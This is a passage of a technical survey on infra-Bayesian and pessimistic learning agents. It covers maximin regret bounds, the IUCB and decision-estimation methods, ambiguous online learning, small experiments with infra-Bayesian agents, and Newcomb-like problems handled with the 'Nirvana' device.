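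The agent has a prior over a countable class of complete world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round it lists the models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over the listed models. Suppose three models have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and lever B's chance of paying under them is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. With β = 0.85, the list contains the first two models, so B's worst-case chance of paying is 0.6 and the agent prefers it to lever A. With β = 0.95, the list contains all three, so B's worst-case chance falls to 0.1 and the agent pulls A.

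To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right. It lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. In the two-door example, when both possibilities are on the agent's list, each door has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent lets the mentor choose.

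Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help approaches 0. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that agrees with it until event E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict everything equally well, so the ratio c of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, μ_E stays on the list, and any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

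(1 − β)/(c·w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment.

Nobody has to define E, or even recognise it when it happens, as long as a program within certain limits on time and memory could detect it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could make w(μ) much larger in practice. The result applies equally to good events, so an agent this cautious won't try a beneficial novelty either unless the mentor does so first.

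If heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is, so it isn't simply imitating its mentor. Cohen and Hutter offer a tractable algorithm only for very simple classes of models, but they hope approximations will keep some of these properties.

Both theories use maximin, but they address different problems. Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses and has no special protection against traps. Pessimism and a mentor protect Cohen and Hutter's agent against traps, but the proofs assume that the true environment is in the agent's class of models and that the mentor's policy is in its class of mentor-models. The safety proof depends heavily on the true environment being in the class. Otherwise, there may be no model that matches it perfectly until the disaster,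 and the agent can discard the models that predict the disaster because they predicted something unrelated badly.

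## Regret bounds against a worst-case standard

A regret bound limits the total reward the agent can lose over T rounds. We can use it to work out how long learning takes, which we can't do if we know only that a class of hypotheses is learnable.

### Which losses count

As before, L_H(x) is the least the agent can expect from action x under hypothesis H. Let L*_H be the highest of these guarantees. The *maximin regret* of a policy π is

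Reg(π, H, T) = T·L*_H − min over environments consistent with H of E[r₁ + … + r_T].

An environment is consistent with H if it always draws the outcome from a distribution in H's credal set for the chosen action. Suppose lever A pays with probability 0.5 and lever B with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The best guarantee is 0.6, so an agent that pulls A a hundred times has a regret of 10.

Research on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight instead. Appel and Kosoy point out that this standard can be hopeless in robust MDPs. They cite a theorem by Yi Tian and colleagues that gives a family of robust MDPs in which this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

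An agent can have zero maximin regret while earning much less than it could have in hindsight. In a combination-lock problem, for example, each episode consists of 20 presses of a left or right button, followed by a payment that the agent knows only to be between 0 and 1. The operator secretly picks one sequence, pays 1 for it and nothing for any other. The agent could have earned 1 in every episode by entering that sequence. But there are more than a million sequences and each failure rules out only one, so the agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. Its maximin regret is zero throughout, because its hypothesis guarantees no payment.

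Maximin regret is a stricter standard than it may seem, because the agent must keep it low for every hypothesis in its class, and several can be true at once. Suppose lever B pays with probability 0.8, and the class contains "at least 0.3", "at least 0.6" and "at least 0.7". All three are true, so an agent with low regret under each must average nearly 0.7 or more. In a favorable environment, the agent therefore does about as well as the highest guarantee among the true hypotheses, or better, though it may not reach 0.8.

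The recovering lever, which yields 0.9 after a pull of A and 0.6 after a pull of B, fits this pattern if two pulls count as one action. One possible hypothesis is then "A followed by B yields at least 1.4 in total", and an agent that learns it earns 0.7 per round. Episodic robust MDPs also fit this framework if a whole policy for an episode counts as a single action.

### Three roads

Kosoy's traffic example has a third road, which crosses both the beach road and the cinema road. Each day the city chooses how long the lights stay green and red at the two crossings, and then observes the number of trips on each road. If a light is green for g seconds and red for r, a driver waits r²/(2(g + r)) seconds on average. The city wants to minimise the total waiting time.

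A hypothesis consists of two numbers, the expected total of leisure trips and the expected number φ of trips on the third road. Both are unknown but stay the same from day to day. As before, the division of leisure trips between beach and cinema is left open. With 0.6 leisure trips, three possible settings compare as follows:

| Lights for leisure drivers | Wait per trip to beach, cinema | Wait per trip on third road | Highest expected total wait |
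|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s green, 30 s red at both crossings | 7.5, 7.5 | 15 | 4.5 + 15φ |
| 60 s green, 30 s red at both crossings | 5, 5 | 40 | 3 + 40φ |
| 60 s green, 30 s red on the beach road only | 5, 7.5 | 27.5 | 4.5 + 27.5φ |

The second setting gives the best guarantee if φ is below 0.06, and the first does if φ is above 0.06. The third is never best, because everyone may go to the cinema.

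A stochastic bandit doesn't fit this problem, since the same lights can lead to different traffic patterns on different days. If the city had only a few settings, it could use an algorithm for adversarial bandits, which allow rewards to change arbitrarily. But light durations form a continuous range, and with infinitely many actions these algorithms work only if each day's reward depends on the action in a regular way, for example linearly. That condition could fail here, because drivers might all switch roads once a red light gets a second longer. Kosoy requires regularity only in how the credal set depends on the action, and nature may choose from that set arbitrarily.

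### Optimism about the hypothesis, pessimism within it

Kosoy's algorithm for such problems, *IUCB* ("imprecise UCB"), repeats three steps:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, find the one with the highest best guarantee.
2. Repeat the action that achieves this guarantee, and keep track of the average outcome.
3. Once there are enough data to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially, discard those that fit the average outcome too badly, and start again.

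After n repetitions, a hypothesis fits the average "too badly" if its parameters are more than η/√n away from any that would fit it exactly, where η sets the confidence level. The agent stops repeating the action once the worst-fitting hypothesis is at least 2(D + 1)η/√n away, where D is the dimension of the parameter space.

Suppose the city knows that there are 0.6 leisure trips, but knows only that φ is between 0.02 and 0.2. The most optimistic hypothesis is φ = 0.02, under which the expected wait is at most 3.8 with long green lights for leisure drivers and 4.8 with even lights, so the city tries the long green lights. If the data then show that φ is between 0.09 and 0.11, the most optimistic remaining value is 0.09. The limits become 6.6 for long green lights and 5.85 for even lights, so the city switches to even lights.

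The agent is optimistic in choosing a hypothesis but pessimistic about what nature will do under it. As long as the true hypothesis hasn't been discarded, the guaranteed reward under the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one. If the outcomes keep fitting the chosen hypothesis, the agent gets that reward, even if the hypothesis is false. If they don't fit, the agent learns something, as with UCB.

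With W linear equations defining each credal set, the expected regret is at most about

(R/S)·D²·W^(5/6)·√T,

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T. The number of actions doesn't appear, because IUCB takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis.

S and R describe the geometry of the problem. S is the sine of the smallest angle at which the equations of a credal set cut the boundary of the space of possible outcomes. When S is small, a tiny error in the equations can greatly change the worst case. For example, the space could be a disc of radius 1 and the credal set the part of a straight line inside it. If the line passes 0.995 from the centre, it cuts the edge at an angle with a sine of about 0.1, and the part inside extends 0.1 to either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outward by 0.005 shrinks that part to a point. Many natural cases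 avoid this problem. S is 1 if the credal set fixes one probability or one conditional probability, and at least 1/k if it fixes k logically independent probabilities.

R acts like a condition number in numerical analysis. It can be large if the equations respond strongly to some changes in the parameters and barely to others, which makes the latter hard to learn. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on both S and R, whatever the algorithm, but the exact dependence is unknown.

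Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T, if the hypotheses are clearly separated. Whenever a false hypothesis has a guaranteed reward at least as high as the true one's but leads to a worse action, the two credal sets for that action must be at least some fixed distance apart. Nature then can't imitate the false hypothesis while giving less reward than that hypothesis guarantees. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) also obtains logarithmic regret, for zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. Its algorithm, Maximin-UCB, keeps an optimistic payoff estimate for each pair of moves by the agent and its opponent. A pair whose payoff is Δ below the best guarantee adds at most about 2 + 6 log T/Δ to the regret. This regret is measured against the best guarantee of a single fixed move, but an agent that randomises can often guarantee more.

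### Why the reward isn't enough feedback

The city sees how many people used each road as well as the total waiting time. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees only its reward. Kosoy's method would be of little use there, because its credal sets come from linear equations in the expected outcome. If the outcome is a single number, such an equation either fixes its mean, which gives an ordinary stochastic bandit, or doesn't constrain it at all.

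The natural alternative is an inequality, such as "this action earns at least 0.6 on average". Kosoy reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds, and proves a lower bound for a related family in which the agent even sees more than its reward. The agent chooses a direction in a space with d dimensions, and it earns more the further the outcome lies in that direction. Each hypothesis only limits how far the mean outcome can lie in one particular direction, which the agent doesn't know. Unless the agent chooses roughly the opposite direction, nature can give it the worst possible reward without revealing anything useful. Regret then grows at least as fast as T^((d − 3)/(d − 1)), which is T^0.9 for 21 dimensions.

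One way around this is to treat powers of the reward as additional outcomes. For rewards between 0 and 1, "the mean of r² is 0.25" is an equation, but the mean reward can still be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

IUCB works for hypotheses with a particular linear structure. To measure the difficulty of any class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. The idea is that a good choice of action either earns nearly as much as a hypothesis predicts or produces evidence against that hypothesis.

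Suppose the agent has a prediction q(a), a probability distribution over outcomes, for every action a. To compare predictions with hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy use the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is

D²(p, q) = ½ Σ (√p(o) − √q(o))²,

summed over outcomes o. The *asymmetric distance* from one set of distributions Ψ to another set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over p in Ψ of min over q in Φ of D(p, q).

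The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0 whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. Suppose the agent predicts that a lever pays with probability 0.9, and the hypothesis is that this probability is at least 0.7. The distance from the prediction to the hypothesis is then 0, and data that match the prediction would give no reason to reject the hypothesis. The distance in the other direction is positive, because the hypothesis also allows other probabilities, such as 0.7.

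Let f(a) be the predicted reward of action a. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* of a class, for a given prediction, is

dec(ε) = min over p of max over μ of E[L*_H − f(a)], subject to E[D²(q(a) → H(a))] ≤ ε².

The agent chooses p, a probability distribution over actions. An opponent then chooses μ, which gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1, and the expectations use both. The opponent looks for hypotheses under which the agent could earn much more than it expects, but which the agent's actions would hardly test. "Fuzzy" refers to the weights. In Foster's version, a hypothesis counts fully if it is close enough to the prediction and not at all otherwise. In the fuzzy version, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still count with weight 1/2.

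For example, suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for lever A and 0.4 for lever B, and ε² is 0.001. Its class contains two hypotheses, which are the same for A. Under the first, B pays at least 0.7, and under the second, B can pay anything. If the agent always pulls A, it never tests the first hypothesis, under which B's guaranteed payoff is 0.2 more than the agent expects to earn, so the coefficient is at least 0.2. If it always pulls B, it expects 0.1 less than the 0.5 that A guarantees, and the coefficient is about 0.10. Pulling B about 21% of the time minimizes the coefficient, at 0.041, and halving ε halves this minimum.

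The algorithm *Estimations to Decisions* turns the coefficient into a policy. In each round,

1. an estimator uses the history to predict the outcome of every action;
2. the agent finds the p that achieves the minimum for this prediction and draws an action from it;
3. after seeing the outcome, the agent discards every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the predictions so far exceeds a limit β.

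The regret is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where dec(ε) is now the largest value for any prediction. The true hypothesis stays within the limit β with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, the predictions overestimate the reward by at most α in total. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, as in the example, the first term grows like √T when β stays fixed.

### A market with a pessimist

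For ordinary hypotheses, a small β implies a small α, since accurate predictions can't overestimate the reward by much. Appel and Kosoy give a toy example where this fails for hypotheses that are sets. A true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction lies inside the hypothesis's set, so it counts as perfectly accurate, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round. If another arm reliably gave 0.85, an agent that trusted these predictions could keep choosing the worse arm forever.

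The *robust universal estimator* controls both errors with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from its set. Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money if the actual rewards are lower than predicted. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can end up with more than this total, so neither kind of error can go on for too long.

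In the toy case, any prediction from 0.7 to 1 satisfies the hypothesis's bettor, and the pessimist pulls the prediction down towards 0.7. Suppose the market stayed at 0.9 anyway. The pessimist starts with nearly half the money, and in each round its wealth is multiplied by

1 + √(ln 2/T)·(predicted reward − actual reward).

In a run of a million rounds, an average overestimate of 0.1 would double its wealth in about 8,300 rounds. It would then own almost everything, so the market has to lower its prediction before that happens.

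For a finite class of K hypotheses, β is at most ln(2K/δ) and α is at most a constant times √T. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is at most about 14.5 and α is at most about 5.4√T, or 0.0054 per round over a million rounds. For an infinite class, the estimator can use finitely many hypotheses and slightly widen their credal sets so that together they cover the whole class.

### How good the bounds are

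The coefficient separates classes that an agent can learn at a reasonable rate from those it can't. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows no faster than T^p for some p < 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate. The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, they are about T^(3/4) and T^(1/2), even ignoring the regret added by estimation.

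For Kosoy's linear problems, the new theory replaces the factor D² in the regret bound with D, where D is the number of unknown parameters. The bound for ordinary linear bandits is also proportional to D.

The other main result concerns robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent has to learn the sets of transition probabilities while acting. Let S now be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound is

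H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3)

in the work of Tian and colleagues. The new bound grows more slowly with T, but it isn't always smaller. One factor of H in the older bound comes from allowing larger total rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and four actions, that means more than 40 million episodes.

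The proof replaces each robust MDP with a simpler hypothesis. For each state and step, it specifies one action and a lower bound on that action's reward plus a value for the next state, and it does not constrain the other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the simpler one, and low regret under the simpler one implies low regret under the original. Inequalities like this lower bound caused trouble in Kosoy's example with directions, but here there are finitely many states and actions, and the regret bound grows with the number of each.

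Both results assume that the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis. The result for robust MDPs also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so a mistake in one episode does not harm the next. This result therefore does not cover the permanent traps described in the previous section.

The algorithms are also too slow to be practical. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in these robust MDPs. Such an algorithm is known for the case in which the agent sees its opponent's moves, but a robot that treats the weather as its opponent, for example, can't see what other weather was possible.

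*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines running time for robust bandits and compares them with *smoothed* adversaries, which may not concentrate too much probability on any small set of outcomes. One example is an adversary restricted to the earlier set of distributions, which give none of 20 outcomes a probability above 1/10. A learner can learn efficiently against smoothed adversaries if it has a fast optimisation procedure for the class. But this learner knows the adversary's credal set from the start, whereas in a robust bandit it has to learn the set.

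### Predicting a set of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without actions, rewards or probabilities. In each round, the learner sees an instance x, predicts a set of labels α, and then sees one label y. A hypothesis h gives the set h(x) of labels that can occur. For a car at rest, h(x) might consist of its current position and every position it could physically reach if the driver accelerated.

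If h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner is overconfident if its prediction α excludes the observed label, and underconfident if α includes a label that h* rules out. The prediction doesn't have to equal h*(x), because the learner can't discover that a label is permitted if it never occurs.

In classical online learning, where each instance has one correct label, the number of mistakes over T rounds either stays below a fixed limit or can grow in proportion to T. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning adds exactly one more possibility, in which the number of mistakes grows like √T up to logarithmic factors.

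Suppose the instances are whole numbers with labels 0 and 1. Both labels are possible for every number except one, which always has label 1, and the learner doesn't know which number that is. It can predict {0, 1} for each number until that number has appeared 100 times, always with label 1, and then predict {1} unless a 0 appears. Over 10,000 rounds, the special number causes at most 100 underconfident predictions. Any other number can cause one overconfident prediction, but only after appearing 100 times, so there are fewer than 100 overconfident predictions. The learner therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total. An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 100.

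A learner can't detect its own underconfidence, which makes the problem difficult. If it predicts {0, 1} and sees a 1, it can't tell whether 0 was possible. Feedback is also limited in *apple tasting*, an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it tastes it. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes.

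The mistake bounds assume the true hypothesis is in the class, and Kosoy's first attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods don't work without it. Kosoy also leaves for future work hypotheses that predict sets of probability distributions, as in the bandit problems.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a more lenient criterion from work by Joshi and colleagues. The learner names a single label and makes a mistake only if the true hypothesis rules that label out. In the example with whole numbers, the learner could always answer 1 and never be wrong. The criterion is enough for a learner that needs one acceptable continuation of a sequence, but it doesn't require the learner to find out what else could happen.

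## Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent in 2026 and present it as the first working implementation. It runs on very small problems and does not use the algorithms behind these regret bounds. It handles decisions with finitely many outcomes and no states, so an action can affect the agent's reward and knowledge but not the situation it faces next.

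### How the agent stores its beliefs

The agent's beliefs are a finite list of a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets that infra-Bayesian updating uses. In theory, each one covers infinite histories, which no computer can store directly. But if a lever pays with a fixed probability, the order of the results doesn't matter, and the program only has to record the number of pulls N and the number of payments R. It stores a distribution as a list of possible chances pᵢ with weights cᵢ, which together give any particular sequence with R payments the probability

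Σ cᵢ pᵢᴿ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

As the counts grow, the chances that fit them best dominate this sum, just as they would under Bayes' rule.

There are two ways to combine hypotheses. Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.3 or 0.7. A *Bayesian mixture* gives the two hypotheses weights. If the weights are equal, the next pull is worth 0.5, or 0.58 after the lever has paid once. A *Knightian mixture* puts both hypotheses in a set without weights, and the next pull is worth 0.3, the lower of the two probabilities. The program can also nest one kind of mixture inside the other. For example, an agent may have probabilities for which lever pays more often but none for whether someone has rigged the machine.

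In each round, the agent uses the maximin rule to choose from a finite list of policies, some of which may be randomised. It then draws an action from the chosen policy and updates its beliefs on the result.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed this on four machines with two levers each. When both agents had the same hypotheses and random seeds, their results were identical. The theory already implies this, so the comparison is mainly a check for programming errors.

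### Two levers with known limits

In the first experiment with Knightian uncertainty, lever 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change arbitrarily within these ranges before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2 because its lowest possible probability of reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for lever 1.

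Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the better lever, whereas maximin regret is measured against the best guarantee. Their regret per round is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for lever 2 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for lever 1. The infra-Bayesian agent, which pulls lever 2, therefore has a lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent that pulls lever 1.

But the Bayesian agents in this comparison are easy to beat, because each is certain from the start that the two probabilities lie at one corner of the allowed range, such as 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent with an even prior over the whole range would expect 0.5 from lever 1 and 0.6 from lever 2, so it would also choose lever 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

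An agent could also achieve lower worst-case expected regret than the infra-Bayesian one by pulling lever 1 with probability 0.375 and lever 2 otherwise. Its expected regret would then be at most 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875 per round, provided that the payment probabilities don't depend on which lever it draws. However, its guaranteed reward would be lower, at 0.3625 instead of 0.4. An agent using minimax regret would choose this mixture, but the infra-Bayesian agent uses maximin.

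The agent doesn't learn anything useful in this experiment. Even if lever 1 paid 70% of the time and lever 2 only 40% for a million rounds, the agent would still pull lever 2. That makes sense if an operator may be making lever 1 look attractive to exploit the agent later. But the agent could learn to rely on lever 1 if it also considered the hypothesis that lever 1 always pays at least 60% of the time.

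### A lever with a hidden catastrophe

In the second experiment, the agent must learn which of two levers gives a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000 on each pull.

The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal weight to the two ways of assigning the levers, but it has no probability for the world being risky. The Bayesian agents have the same beliefs about the levers, plus a prior probability of 0.99 or 0.01 that the world is risky. These are the results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for "greedy" Bayesians, which always pull the lever with the higher expected reward:

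| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The dangerous lever's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other lever's. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the dangerous lever, and a median regret of 609.6 to 63 or 64 pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6 corresponds to pulling it in 99 of the 100 rounds.

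The agent makes this mistake because it works out which lever gives a reward more often and then avoids it. The agent plans for a risky world, where that lever is the dangerous one. The other lever behaves the same way in both worlds, so pulling it never gives the agent evidence that it could safely switch.

This caution lowers expected reward by 0.4 per round in a safe world and raises it by 9.6 per round in a risky one. A Bayesian that knows which lever gives a reward more often will also avoid that lever if its probability α of a risky world satisfies 0.7 − 10α < 0.3, which means α > 0.04. A Bayesian with an even prior on safe and risky worlds would therefore make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, with the same gains and losses. Aryal and colleagues tested only α = 0.01 and α = 0.99. The large difference in the risky worlds is good evidence that a confident, wrong prior can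 be disastrous, but it doesn't show that avoiding the disaster requires a credal set.

They also tried *Thompson sampling*, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior in mostly risky worlds, this lowered the median regret only slightly, to 595.2.

This experiment leaves out two of the harder problems from the theory. Even the badly informed Bayesian has the true world among its hypotheses, with a probability of 0.01. And an agent that pulls the dangerous lever loses 1,000 and then faces the same two levers as before, so the lever isn't a trap in the sense of *Performance guarantees*, although Aryal and colleagues call it one.

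### Newcomb's problem

An environment is *policy-dependent* if it reacts to the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks better. But if the car always drives carefully and people know this, they may start cutting it off, which makes its trips longer and less safe.

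The classic example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always yields $1 more than taking only the opaque one. *Causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes, therefore recommends two-boxing. Yet if the predictor is reliable, one-boxers usually get $10 and two-boxers usually get $1.

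Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α. The predictor then expects one-boxing with probability αp + (1 − α)(1 − p), and the agent's expected reward is

10[αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)] + (1 − p).

Always one-boxing is worth 10α, and always two-boxing is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is therefore better if α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1 million, one-boxing is better if α is above 0.5005.

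In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at each level of predictor accuracy. However, Aryal and colleagues had given it that accuracy and the whole payoff table, so each policy had a single known expected reward. The agent had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of comparing actions with the contents of the boxes held fixed. A Bayesian agent that compares whole policies would make the same choices.

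### Learners that take both boxes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare actions. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward each action will bring and, over time, increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues study what happens to such learners when the environment reacts to their policy.

Suppose a learner one-boxes 90% of the time and the predictor knows this. The opaque box is then full 90% of the time, so one-boxing earns an average of $9 and two-boxing $10. The learner starts to two-box more often. At 50%, the averages are $5 and $6, so two-boxing still looks better. If the learner ends up always two-boxing, it earns $1 per round, although always one-boxing would have earned $10.

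Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to two-box every time.

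A learner may also fail to converge. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities and wants to avoid Death, who has predicted its policy. Death goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose or, in the version Bell and colleagues use, to each city with the same probability as the agent. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A learner that always favours one action, apart from occasional exploration, can never settle on this policy. Learners that randomise more smoothly can converge in similar problems if they reduce their randomness slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which even these learners don't converge.

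The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that estimates the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention such a learner as a way around the problem in principle, but say it remains to be seen how practical it is. It would be a useful comparison for an infra-Bayesian learner, since it also evaluates policies but doesn't need credal sets.

### How infra-Bayesianism describes a predictor

The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning specify what the agent will observe after each action, so they can't directly express that the contents of the boxes depend on the policy. Infra-Bayesianism gets around this with *Nirvana*, which the post *belief functions and decision theory* defines as a special observation that ends the history with infinite reward.

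The agent's hypothesis contains one ordinary environment for each policy the predictor might expect. In each environment, the predictor acts on its fixed expectation, and the agent reaches Nirvana if it does something else. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

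The agent plans for the worst case, which is never a wrong prediction, so it one-boxes. Without Nirvana, the two infinite entries would be 0 and 11. One-boxing would then guarantee only 0 and two-boxing would guarantee 1, so under the same rule the agent would two-box.

One can object that the device assumes the answer. If wrong predictions are impossible, one could simply cross out those cells instead of giving them an infinite value that the agent then ignores. On AXRP, Kosoy describes a later formulation that does almost exactly this. A wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. This makes the device less arbitrary, but someone still has to include the hypothesis that the predictor is always right. The theory adds a way to state that hypothesis in terms of actions and observations,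 so that a learning agent can include it among the hypotheses it considers.

Nirvana works only if the agent's behaviour can contradict a wrong prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts money in the second box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent never sees a full second box, so nothing contradicts the prediction and the agent never reaches Nirvana. The worst case is therefore an empty second box, even for an agent that would have taken only that box if it were full.

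Kosoy's condition for avoiding this problem, *pseudocausality*, requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. A little noise is enough to meet this condition. If the second box is sometimes full whatever the predictor expects, an agent that takes only that box when it is full contradicts the wrong prediction and reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, any positive chance of reaching it means the wrong prediction cannot be the worst case. The post also describes a version in which Nirvana is worth a reward of 1 in every later round. It is mathematically cleaner, but it can fail if the test of the prediction is very unlikely or is far in the future.

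Kosoy says that if an agent repeatedly plays a pseudocausal problem of this kind and has the right hypothesis in its prior, its payoff will converge to that of the best policy against a correct predictor. The Newcomb experiment doesn't test this claim about learning, because the program supplied the link between policy and prediction, so the agent didn't have to discover it from experience.

### What a stronger test would need

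The current program works only with finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the experiment with two known intervals, this growth does not indicate a flaw in the agent, because no policy can guarantee an average regret below 0.1875 per round against the better lever when the probabilities can change arbitrarily, and the agent's maximin regret is zero. However, because regret grows at this rate, the experiments provide no evidence about how quickly an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a useful regularity.

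A direct test would use an environment that is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely but has a regularity the agent can exploit, such as a bit sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0. For policy-dependent environments, one could use a range of problems instead of a few famous puzzles. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) proposes running agents through many environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would have done. In either case, the Bayesian agents should have reasonable priors, and where the environment reacts to policies, they too should be able to compare policies.

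Aryal and colleagues say some extensions are under way and name multi-step decisions as a priority. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published multi-step version or independent replication. Multi-step problems would depend much more on the infra-Bayesian update, because the agent would have to keep to a plan as observations came in.

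## Reward when knowledge is incomplete

The agents in these experiments knew the exact value of each outcome. A designer can change these values in many ways without changing the behaviour of an agent that has a single probability distribution, but some of the same changes alter the behaviour of an agent that has a credal set.

### A bonus the agent can't influence

With the urn that gives red with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8, a maximin agent prefers ticket C, a sure 4, to ticket A, which pays 10 on red but is worth only 2 in the worst case. Now suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 10 if the ball is black, whichever ticket it holds:

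| | Red | Black | Expected value | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plus bonus | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C plus bonus | 4 | 14 | 14 − 10p | 6 |

The agent now takes A. A Bayesian wouldn't change tickets, because the bonus adds 10(1 − p) to the value of both. Under maximax, the choice also changes, but in the opposite direction, from A to C. Maximality, E-admissibility and minimax regret all compare options under the same distribution, so the bonus cancels and doesn't affect the choice.

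The maximin agent's switch makes some sense, because someone who already stands to win on black can use a ticket on red as insurance. But the switch means a designer can't leave something out of the reward just because the agent can't control it. For the same reason, the infra-Bayesian update depends on payoffs in branches that didn't occur.

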